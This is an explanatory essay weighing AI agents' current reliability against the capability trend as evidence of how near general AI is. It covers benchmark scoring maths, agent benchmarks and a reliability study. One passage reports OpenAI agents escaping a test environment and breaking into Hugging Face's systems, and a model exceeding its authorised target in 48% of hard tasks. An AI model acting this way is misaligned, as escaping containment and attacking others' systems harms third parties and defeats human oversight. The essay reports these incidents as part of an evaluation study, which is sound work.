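# Does present reliability or the capability trend say more about how near general AI is?

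## What do capability, reliability and general AI mean here?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI) is an AI system that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. People who try to judge how near it is tend to look at how fast the best AI systems are improving and how often those systems still get ordinary tasks wrong. These two kinds of evidence currently conflict. AI models solve mathematics problems that most experts can't solve, but they also fail at office tasks that a junior employee could do, sometimes an hour after completing the same task.

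The disagreement became unusually public on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its model GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". In a longer statement quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, he guessed that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He was even less specific in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. Jensen Huang, who runs the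 chipmaker Nvidia, wrote without qualification that "AGI has arrived".

Astra had just set a record on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the test, calls the model a step change but says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. It adds that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed goals. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, complained in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition.

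Models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state falsehoods as fact. According to Live Science, OpenAI's internal tests found a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra, against 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured 51% for Astra and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its own tests. The Artificial Analysis results can support the view that AGI is far off, because the rate is still 51%, or that it is near, because the rate fell from 92%.

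### Agents, capability and reliability

Most of this argument concerns agents, which are AI models that work toward a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser, files or a command line. To do this, a model needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and permission to act. Changing the harness can change results greatly. Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when ARC Prize replaced a harness that carries forward only the model's own notes with one that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. A score therefore measures the model and harness together, even when a headline mentions only the model.

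Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time. Reliability is how dependably it does what it can do. A reliable agent succeeds consistently from run to run, copes with small changes such as a reworded request or a renamed file, and, when it does fail, fails in foreseeable ways that do limited harm.

Reliability also includes how a system behaves when it fails, which a success rate doesn't measure. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI afterwards built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and that Astra never did. If two agents finish equally few of those tasks, one that gives up is more reliable than one that attacks somebody else's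 server.

The capability trend is the change over time in the best measured capability, which forecasters extend into the future. It might track the record score on a benchmark, or the length of task that leading models complete half the time. The best result may be a peak from repeated runs. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, used the industry word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning an evaluation with slightly different prompts, harnesses or amounts of computing power until a peak score turns up. Live Science reports that they were commenting on figures OpenAI had revised around Astra's launch. A peak score is legitimate evidence about capability but poor evidence about what a customer will get on an ordinary run.

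### Scoring repeated attempts

Researchers can make the distinction exact by giving an agent the same task several times. Three measures do most of the work. The chance of success in one attempt is pass@1. The chance of success in at least one of k attempts is pass@k. The chance of success in all k attempts is pass^k. If an agent has the same chance p of solving the task each time, and the attempts are independent, then:

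- pass@1 = p
- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is pass@k. If p is strictly between 0 and 1, pass@k rises toward 100% and pass^k falls toward zero as k increases. On a benchmark with many tasks, researchers calculate each measure for each task, then average across tasks.

Because p is unknown, an evaluator has to estimate these quantities from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the usual estimate of pass^k is C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With six successes in eight runs, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four contain only successes, so the estimated pass^4 is 21%. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth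 power instead gives (6/8)^4, or 32%. On average, this method overestimates pass^4 because it in effect lets the same successful run count more than once.

The matching estimate for pass@k is 1 − C(n−c,k)/C(n,k). Here it comes to 100%, because only two of the eight runs failed and any four must therefore include a success. The same eight runs can score 100% or 21%, depending on whether the evaluator is measuring the chance of at least one success in four runs or the chance that all four succeed.

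Now take two agents. Agent A succeeds 80% of the time on every task. Agent B always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 80%, and a leaderboard that reports a single attempt would rank them level. Over four attempts they come apart:

| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 99.8% | 41% |
| Agent B | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Agent A's failures are chance failures, which occur on tasks that the same agent solves on other runs. Agent B's are repeatable failures, which recur on every run of the same task. The two kinds need different remedies. If someone can easily check Agent A's answers, as a programmer can by running a test, they can run the agent four times and keep an answer that works. Without such a check, Agent A gets through four jobs without a mistake less than half the time. Extra attempts don't help Agent B, but once its owner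 learns which fifth of the work it can't do, a person can do that fifth and leave the rest to the agent.

Agent A can do everything on the list. Agent B can do less, but anyone can depend on it for what it does. Which agent is closer to general AI depends on whether "general" refers to what a system can do or to what it can be trusted with.

Real agents presumably mix the two patterns. An agent that always solves 60% of tasks and has an even chance on each of the others again has a pass@1 of 80%, with a pass@4 of 97.5% and a pass^4 of 62.5%. As the number of attempts grows, its pass@k approaches 100%, the share of tasks it can solve at all, and its pass^k approaches 60%, the share it always solves. The gap between those two limits is the share of tasks it sometimes solves and sometimes fails. A pass@1 of 80% is compatible with any pass^4 from 41% to 80%, depending on how the failures are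 spread across tasks.

A failure can seem repeatable even when the agent is sometimes able to solve the task. An agent with a 5% chance of success per run will still fail eight runs in a row about two times in three. A failure may also be repeatable only in a particular setup, since a model that fails a task in one harness may solve it easily in another.

### What counts as general AI

*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by the AGI Society, a research association in the field, points out that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, test or threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. The many candidate tests differ considerably in how much reliability they require.

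OpenAI's Charter has the best-known definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Business Standard quotes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition on tests of human intelligence. ARC Prize defines AGI in terms of learning. Jensen Huang used a modest working definition, described in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, when he first declared AGI achieved in March 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*).

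| Source | What counts as AGI | Is dependable work part of it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, in Business Standard | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Yes, through autonomy |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The cognitive range and proficiency of a well-educated adult | In part |
| ARC Prize | Learning any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human | Not directly |
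| Huang in March 2026, in R&D World | An agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars | No, one success is enough |

Huang's definition is only about peak performance. It is met if one of 100,000 agents succeeds, which is pass@k with a very large k. He recognized its limits himself, putting the odds of those 100,000 agents building Nvidia at zero. A lasting company needs a very large number of consecutive decisions to go tolerably well, which is much closer to pass^k.

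The Charter definition describes something like a replacement for a worker. An agent that writes invoices doesn't fully replace a worker if the firm still has to employ someone to check every one. But the Charter sets no acceptable error rate, and human workers also make mistakes, so it is unclear how reliable a system must be. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age to the definition's use of economic value, because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward.

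Hendrycks and colleagues divide cognition into ten abilities, weight each at 10%, and score them with tests adapted from human psychometrics. GPT-4 (2023) scores 27% overall. GPT-5 (2025) scores 57%, with full marks in mathematics and zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from experience. A few of the tests bear on reliability, such as one that checks whether the model avoids making things up. But Hendrycks and colleagues say the score does not directly predict automation, so a high score would not by itself mean that a firm could hand over a job.

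Researchers disagree about how to combine such uneven scores. In a plain average, excellent mathematics can make up for having no lasting memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead treats general intelligence as adequacy in every domain, on the grounds that in people a severe deficit in one usually impairs the whole. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores before taking a root, so one zero makes the result zero, and GPT-5's 57% becomes 0%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also reads the well-educated-adult standard as requiring a system to match such an adult in every domain, and concludes that the systems in the 2025 study do not pass.

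Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived with language models, because people can ask them to do an open-ended range of things. He separates generality from level of intelligence, so a pocket calculator counts as superhuman but narrow, and the early language models as general but not very good. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* relays a very different view, which defines AGI almost entirely by reliability: it begins when people can trust the output without checking it.

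Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, gave two answers about how close Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is to AGI, depending on the definition. For One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he tried the model on a range of projects and judged it "almost" there, taking AGI to mean being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do on a computer. He called it "jagged" because its abilities still fall well short of human ones in places. If AGI means consistently running a business independently, he wrote, we are likely not there yet. The model had produced a business plan that would have impressed him from a team of MBA students, but he stopped the experiment before finding out whether it could run the business.

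### What "near" can mean

"Near" usually refers to calendar time. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years (2028 or 2029), according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In December 2025 he had said five to ten years.

People also use "near" to refer to the remaining performance gap. Brockman described progress this way in April 2026 when he put it at "70 to 80%", as R&D World reports, and Hendrycks and colleagues do the same with their 57%. Sometimes "near" refers to the number of problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. Hassabis names several: learning continuously from experience, better memory, reasoning without basic slips, and consistency. Brockman seems to think there are none, since he said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text models are "going to go to AGI". Joscha Bach, one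 of the researchers Musser interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn much better from far less reading.

How soon AGI arrives and how many problems remain are separate questions. Hassabis expects AGI soon but also lists unsolved problems, which is consistent if he expects them to be solved quickly. A field could also need only one more idea to reach AGI and still take thirty years to find it.

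Today's error rate can't date the arrival of general AI without a measure of how fast AI is improving. GPT-5's 57% on the Hendrycks scores could be two years from 100% or fifty. GPT-4 scored 27%, a gain of about 30 points in two and a half years, and a straight line through the two scores reaches 100% early in 2029. That projection deserves little trust because it rests on two models, the newer of them more than a year old. A bigger problem is that three of the ten abilities (memory storage, memory retrieval and speed) did not improve at all between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and they account for 23 of the 43 missing points. If each ability continues at its own rate, the total never reaches 100%.

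Predicting a date from a rate of progress also requires a threshold for general AI. If 80% on the same scale were good enough, the straight line would reach it in mid-2027. By Agüera y Arcas's definition, the date has already passed. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage set a threshold in advance, as AGI Society recounts, requiring an AI to complete at least eight of ten very different tasks. Marcus credits Astra with one or two, but that doesn't give a date because nobody has measured how fast the count is rising.

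## How often do current agents fail at real work?

The best AI agents of late 2026 fail nearly four times in ten on ShellBench, a test built from everyday requests. The OpenClaw Foundation, the nonprofit behind the open-source harness OpenClaw, published the test with several partners on 24 November 2026. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) reports results for twelve models on 100 tasks. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 62.5% of its attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's much cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol scored within about a point of it, while the weakest model, GPT-6 Luna, passed 18.8%.

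The tasks are based on 10.5 million requests that users of personal AI assistants had agreed to share for research. The researchers grouped similar requests, and developers built tasks around the most common kinds. An agent gets a short request and a folder with a median of 188 files, such as emails, receipts, calendar exports and saved web pages, some of which are out of date. In one task, a woman wants a place for dinner with three friends, one allergic to shellfish and one to sesame. A saved web page lists one restaurant as open, but a newer email says it is closed for a private party. Another restaurant has a free table, but at the wrong branch.

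Each model attempted each task three times in each of five harnesses and at each of three levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. With one combination left out, there were 53,100 runs. GPT-6.1 Sol judged the results on 90 of the tasks against a list of 5 to 13 criteria, and a run passed only if it met all of them. Code tests graded the other ten.

### Chance failures and repeatable failures

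Koc and colleagues also found that Astra, in the same setup, passed at least one of three attempts on 75.1% of tasks and all three on 48.8%. If its chance of success had been 62.5% on every task, it would have passed at least one attempt on 95% of tasks (1 − 0.375³) and all three on only 24% (0.625³). The real figures are much closer together, so Astra's failures must be concentrated on particular tasks.

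The three published rates also determine how many sets of three contained exactly one pass and how many contained exactly two, because the average number of passes per set must be 3 × 0.625.

| Passes in three attempts | Astra on ShellBench | If every task had a 62.5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 5.3% |
| One | 11.5% | 26.4% |
| Two | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| Three | 48.8% | 24.4% |

About two-thirds of Astra's failed attempts belong to sets in which all three attempts failed. A second attempt in the same setup passes about 86% of the time if Astra has just passed the task, but only about 23% of the time if it has just failed. Retrying also helps only if somebody notices that the first attempt failed. Much of what looks like unreliability in Astra's 62.5% pass rate is closer to missing capability, because Astra seldom or never completes those tasks in that setup.

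Three runs per task are too few to tell whether Astra seldom solves a task or never does. Suppose it always solves 42% of the tasks, never solves 22%, and has a 56% chance on the rest. Or suppose it has a 92% chance on 63% of the tasks and a 12% chance on the other 37%, so that no task is certain to succeed or certain to fail. Both versions match all three published figures to within a percentage point. Over ten attempts, however, the first would pass every time on a little over 40% of the tasks, and the second on roughly a quarter. The first would pass at least once on 78% of the tasks, and the second on 90%. Predicting how reliably an agent will process a hundred invoices therefore takes many more than three runs.

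Inconsistent grading may also account for some of the variation between runs. Koc (2026) points out in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that the judge graded each run only once. When the researchers had unchanged submissions graded repeatedly, six of 40 received both a pass and a fail. In some of the table's mixed sets, the agent may therefore have done equally good work each time but received different grades.

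Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) reports similar results from a test that ran 26 models five times on each of 80 questions about real spreadsheets and documents, such as health spending reports and financial models. Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both answered 64% of the questions correctly in a single attempt. Opus 5 answered 54% correctly on all five attempts, and Gemini answered 41%. If they had had the same 64% chance on every question, they would have answered 11% correctly all five times. Gemini answered 81% correctly at least once, so on 40% of the questions it was right on some attempts and wrong on others.

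The leaderboard has since changed, and the ranking still depends on the measure. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, by early December 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score for success in all five attempts, at 62.5%. Inkling 2 Small led on single attempts, at 71.3%, and Inkling 2 Mini led on at least one success in five attempts, at 91.3%.

### How much the grading matters

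ShellBench gives no partial credit, which greatly lowers the pass rate on the dinner task. Together, the models chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. Another 331 failed only because the note did not name all the files that supported the choice on budget and timing. Zainab had asked for the exact files, so these agents did ignore an instruction, but she and her friends would still have had a safe dinner in the right place. The benchmark gives these notes the same grade as one that sends the group to a closed restaurant.

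Koc and colleagues rescored the runs without some of these criteria to see how much they matter. Dropping the criteria on naming sources raises Astra's pass rate from 62.5% to 70.5%, and also dropping those on outdated information raises it to 74.7%. Together, the two changes remove about a third of Astra's failures, but even under this lenient scoring it fails about a quarter of the time. The second change is also harder to defend, since an outdated record can send somebody to the wrong place on the wrong day.

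Across all runs, 15.7% failed at least one safety criterion, as did 9.4% of Astra's runs, but these failures include both harmful actions and incomplete answers. Some are plainly serious. In a task about freight charges, 40% of the submissions recommended a duplicate or otherwise incorrect payment. But in the tasks chosen for public release, the safety criterion that agents failed most often requires a plan that keeps a child's school pickup covered, and an answer that doesn't mention the pickup fails it. The researchers judge that leaving something out is enough to fail six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in those tasks. Still, the safety failures are not just a side effect of poor work in general, because about one in ten of the runs that met every correctness criterion (2,589 of 26,151) failed on safety.

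The judge also makes mistakes, and because nobody regraded whole submissions, it isn't clear whether the true pass rate is above or below 62.5%. Human annotators regraded a sample of 278 of the judge's decisions on single criteria and overturned 16 of the 80 fails and 12 of the 198 passes. Fails were wrong more often, and one wrong fail is enough to fail a whole run, so the agents may be better than their scores. But a passing run typically depends on seven or eight separate passes. If 6% of those are wrong, independently of one another, more than a third of the passing runs contain a fault that the judge missed. The share would be smaller if the errors cluster on criteria that are hard to judge, as they probably do.

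The harness affects scores less than the model does overall, but it can change the ranking of the best models. Koc and colleagues attribute 96% of the variation in scores to the model and less than 1% to the harness, partly because the comparison includes some very weak models. Among the five best models, the harness accounts for 16.5%. Astra passed 65.3% of attempts in a harness called Pi and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code, where it fell well behind Fable 5.2. The share of tasks Astra passed on all three attempts ranged from 38% in Claude Code to 55% in OpenAI's Codex.

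A harness can also change small behaviors that strict grading penalizes heavily. In the dinner task, GPT-6.1 Sol failed only on naming sources in eight of nine attempts in Codex, and in one of nine in OpenClaw. When the researchers dropped the criteria on sources and outdated information, Codex moved from fourth place among the harnesses to first. The OpenClaw Foundation has an obvious stake in this comparison, but its harness led the original ranking by only a hundredth of a point.

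### Longer professional work

Agents do much worse when the job is an entire freelance project. The Remote Labor Index has 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, they represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, or more than 25 hours each on average. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

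When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the index, the best agent did at least as well as the professional on 2.5% of projects. Less than eight months later, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of the Fable 5.2 in ShellBench. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for the same model.) Fable 5 therefore still fell short on about five projects in six. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. All three models ran in stronger harnesses than earlier models did, so the gain is not due to the models alone.

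Scores are far higher on Google DeepMind's benchmark of office work, mainly because it awards partial credit. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) sets 200 tasks from 83 occupations, each written by someone with at least five years' experience in the job. A typical task includes half a dozen files, such as floor plans, circuit diagrams, X-rays or maps, and requires a finished report, spreadsheet or slide deck. An AI grader checks the result against an average of 71 criteria, weighted by importance. Fable 5.2 satisfied 73.3% of the weighted criteria, Gemini 4 Carbon 71.9% and Claude Opus 5.5 71.0%. GPT-6 Astra, which came first in ShellBench, came last with 69.3%.

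A manager would probably consider a report that met 73% of the requirements less than 73% finished, because somebody has to find the other 27% before sending it out. Singh and colleagues do not publish the share of deliverables that met every criterion, since they consider it too sensitive to a single small miss or grading error. Their data support the concern about grading errors. In a check against human experts, the grader wrongly failed 2.1% of the criteria that the experts passed. If such errors are independent, a flawless deliverable with 71 criteria would pass all of them only about 22% of the time.

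The benchmark separates the criteria that four older models already met in most of their runs from the harder ones. No model scored above 57% on the harder criteria. All four scored 95 to 96% on the easy ones, but an average task has about 35 of these, so a model still misses one or two per deliverable, though some of those misses will be grading errors. Each model attempted each task only once, so the results can't show whether it would miss the same criteria again.

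These tests measure different things, and their headline figures should not be averaged or ranked against one another.

| Test | Typical job | What counts | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShellBench | A short personal request with a large folder of files | Every criterion met in one attempt | 62.5% of attempts |
| AA-AnalystAgent | A question about spreadsheets and documents | The right answer on all five attempts | 62.5% of questions |
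| MKA | A professional report, workbook or slide deck | Weighted share of criteria met | 73.3% of criteria |
| Remote Labor Index | A freelance project averaging over 25 hours | Work at least as good as a paid professional's | 15.8% of projects |

Research is harder to score with a list of criteria. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show that an agent can complete every technical step and still produce research that a specialist won't accept.

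Success rates can also include tasks that agents completed with human help. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that a person had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. A company may be happy with those results, but they are weaker evidence of general AI if the definition requires a system to be highly autonomous, as the one in OpenAI's Charter does.

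### What goes wrong

Many failures begin with context that the agent missed or misjudged. Artificial Analysis sorted 1,567 failed attempts by ten leading models in its analyst test by fault, allowing more than one per attempt. In 57% of them, the model committed early to a wrong source or interpretation and defended it to the end. The median model misread specialist terms in 38% of its failures, and in 43% it replaced information in the documents with its own assumptions. In a simpler case from ShellBench, a travel task, a third of the submissions failed a criterion that required them to reject a saved train page from an earlier trip and to give up a nonrefundable seat if keeping it meant missing a pickup.

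Agents also often get amounts wrong, and not always because of bad arithmetic. The agents that recommended a wrong freight payment had both the right records and misleading ones in the folder. In another ShellBench task, dividing the profit from a market booth, nearly a quarter of the submissions either relied on draft or copied figures or publicly displayed transaction identifiers. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made errors in modelling, scaling or addition in 51% of its failures on the analyst test.

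In other cases, the agent has the facts but ignores a constraint. In a task to arrange a clinic appointment, 16% of submissions offered a time that clashed with a work commitment or a school run. The missing file names in the dinner task are another example. Such instructions are easy to follow one at a time, and agents meet individual safety criteria in ShellBench 94% of the time. But when a task has several criteria, an agent is more likely to miss at least one.

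Unfinished work is rarer. In 711 of the 53,100 ShellBench runs, or 1.3%, the agent failed every criterion, which Koc and colleagues treat as a sign that it left no files. These runs are concentrated in a few pairings of model and harness. Gemini 4 Carbon failed this way in 13 to 14% of its runs in Pi and Claude Code, but in at most 1.3% in each of the other three harnesses. It may be possible to fix a fault like that without improving the model.

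Errors that the agent doesn't notice are the hardest to count, because graders usually see the finished work and not whether the agent had doubts about it. The analyst test gives some evidence, since Gemini skipped verification in 39% of its failures. If an agent has defended a wrong interpretation through a whole task, asking it to look again may produce the same answer with more confidence.

Some faults appear only when agents have to look at pictures. Singh and colleagues found that agents tend to convert documents to text even when the information they need is in a drawing. When the researchers removed the tool for viewing images, Gemini 4 Carbon tried redrawing the pictures with typed characters. This partly worked on clean technical drawings, but on photographs and medical scans its score on the harder criteria fell by 34 to 72 points.

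### How would people do?

None of these figures shows how often a skilled person would fail under the same rules. Koc and colleagues report no human pass rate for ShellBench. Someone who had to search 180 files would probably pick the right restaurant for Zainab's dinner, but might well forget to name one of the five records the criterion requires. Experts wrote reference solutions for MKA, and the experts who graded its deliverables agreed with one another on 99.8% of judgments, so the criteria are clear. But this doesn't show how many of the 71 criteria a second professional would meet on a first attempt.

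The Remote Labor Index comes closest to a human comparison because it measures agents against work that a client paid a freelancer for. But a second competent freelancer given the same brief would not necessarily score 100%, because the two freelancers' work will differ in quality and evaluators would sometimes prefer the first one's.

The choice of tasks also affects the failure rate. ShellBench started from common requests but added complications, and it used an automated review, including trial runs by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, to check whether each task was difficult enough. Test builders have good reason to leave out easy tasks, because a benchmark that every model passes can't be used to compare them. Many users' requests will be simpler than these tasks, so Astra's 37.5% failure rate is not an estimate of how often it fails its users. The rate also doesn't measure the gap between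 Astra and a skilled person, which would require people to attempt the same 100 tasks and be graded by the same judge.

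## Is reliability improving as fast as capability?

A failure rate from a single month can't show whether agents are becoming more reliable. That requires giving older and newer models the same tasks, several times each, and recording more than how often they succeed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* with 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. They found that accuracy climbed steadily over 24 months of releases while overall reliability improved only a little. *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, had reported the same pattern over 18 months, so the finding held when the researchers added newer models.

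### How the Princeton study measures reliability

Rabanser and colleagues took their idea of reliability from industries where failures can kill people, such as aviation and nuclear power. They divide reliability into consistency from run to run, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety, meaning limited harm. The study covers ordinary variation and accidental faults but not deliberate attacks.

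The researchers used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions for a general assistant, which may have to browse the web, run code or open a spreadsheet to find a short answer. People typically get over 90% of them right. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer service agent, talking to a simulated customer and then changing a booking or issuing a refund. The researchers kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24.

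Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then reran the tasks with changes. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reworded each request in five ways, adding typos, abbreviations and half-sentences typical of real users. The test software injected faults such as timeouts into 20% of tool calls. In separate runs, it changed the format of the data, so that 14:00:00 might become 2:00 PM. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the record of each run for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount or a missing identity check.

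These runs produce twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The main ones are:

| Dimension | Metric | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome consistency | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)^2, where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Robustness | Separate scores for rewording, faults and changed formats | Accuracy under the change ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and success rate |
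| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average of (c − y)^2, where c is stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure |
| Safety | Safety score | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations) |

To measure calibration, the researchers group answers by similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated. But its discrimination is 0.5, no better than chance, because it is equally confident on the tasks it fails and the tasks it completes. The Brier score takes both calibration and discrimination into account.

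The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1%. A third of the consistency score depends on outcomes, a third on whether the agent takes the same kinds of steps in the same order, and a third on whether it uses similar amounts of time and money.

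### What improved and what did not

Calibration has improved a lot. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public leaderboard, the worst agent's stated confidence misses its actual success rate by 64 percentage points on average (a score of 0.36), while the best agent's misses by 7. Anthropic's Claude models do particularly well. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers have deliberately trained for calibration, but can't confirm it because the companies keep their training methods secret.

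Safety has improved too. The lowest-ranked agent on the tracker broke at least one rule in 33% of tasks, compared with 2% for the highest-ranked. On τ-bench, the most common violation is still a wrong charge or refund, which would matter to an airline.

Discrimination has generally risen on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. An agent's stated confidence may therefore match its success rate of about three-quarters on such tasks without giving much indication of which ones it got wrong. The most accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 80.0% of the time, but its discrimination score is 0.54, so using its confidence to decide which answers to check would be little better than picking them at random. Its Brier score of 0.81 is slightly worse than the 0.84 it would have earned by stating 80% confidence on every task (1 − 0.8 × 0.2).

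Outcome consistency has improved little, and smaller models often match larger ones on it. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their runs diverge more. Agents tend to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and their costs vary widely, especially on GAIA. The researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in models' answers where they could, so agents may be less consistent in normal use.

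Most agents cope almost perfectly with broken tools and changed formats, but rewording a request can sharply reduce their accuracy. The top-ranked agent on the tracker keeps only 84% of its accuracy when users phrase things differently, while an agent that gets half of its tasks right keeps 96%. Agents may cope well with broken tools partly because that test is lenient. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. An agent therefore has to deal with a fault that remains after the retries in only about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

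### Does the finding hold up?

The improvement in reliability looks small partly because of how the overall score is calculated. On the tracker, accuracy runs from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability runs only from 0.69 to 0.87. But the agent with 16.7% accuracy already scores 0.92 for robustness, because the formula compares it with its own low baseline. Robustness is a third of the overall score, so that third had almost no room to rise. It is fairer to compare how much closer each measure gets to a perfect score. Between the lowest- and highest-ranked agents, the error rate falls by 70% (from 83.3% to 25.4%), and the gap to perfect reliability falls by 58% (from 0.31 to 0.13). Reliability still trails, but by much less than it appears to in the raw scores. This compares agents rather than dates, and the lowest-ranked agent isn't necessarily the oldest.

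The overall score also leaves out safety, one of the areas that improved most, and gives outcome consistency a weight of only one-ninth. It gives the same weight to taking the same steps each time, although a person who varies the order of a job isn't usually less reliable for it. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor may want identical steps while somebody brainstorming may want variety, and they suggest that users drop the metrics they don't need.

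Outcome consistency is closer to what most people mean by reliability. It scores each task as (2p − 1)^2, where p is the agent's chance of success. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task scores 0.36, while an agent that always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 1. Outcome consistency therefore separates chance failures from repeatable ones, which accuracy can't do because both agents average 80%.

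But the consistency score also rises as p, the agent's chance of success on a task, approaches 1. An agent with the same chance of success on every task would score 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%, so some of any improvement comes from higher accuracy. The score rises as p approaches 0 too, since an agent that fails every task every time is perfectly consistent. On the tracker, the agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80, one with 50.3% scores 0.55, and one with 79.0% scores 0.87.

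Outcome consistency, (2p − 1)^2, equals 1 − 4p(1 − p). The chance that two runs of the same task end differently is 2p(1 − p), so the score is 1 minus twice the rate at which two runs disagree. Estimating p from only five runs per task understates that rate by a fifth on average, so a score of 0.64 means that about 22.5% of pairs of runs disagree (0.36 ÷ 2 × 5/4).

Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* gives this same score of 0.64 to an agent with 22.0% accuracy and to one with 74.7%. Nobody who used both would call them equally reliable. The last two columns below follow from the first two:

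| Accuracy on GAIA | Outcome consistency | Chance of succeeding again after a success | Chance of succeeding after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.0% | 0.64 | 49% | 14% |
| 34.7% | 0.70 | 73% | 14% |
| 71.5% | 0.70 | 87% | 33% |
| 74.7% | 0.64 | 85% | 44% |

If reliability means how dependably an agent does what it can do, the third column is a fair measure of it. More accurate agents are much more likely to repeat a success, with the figure rising from 49% to 85%, while outcome consistency does not change.

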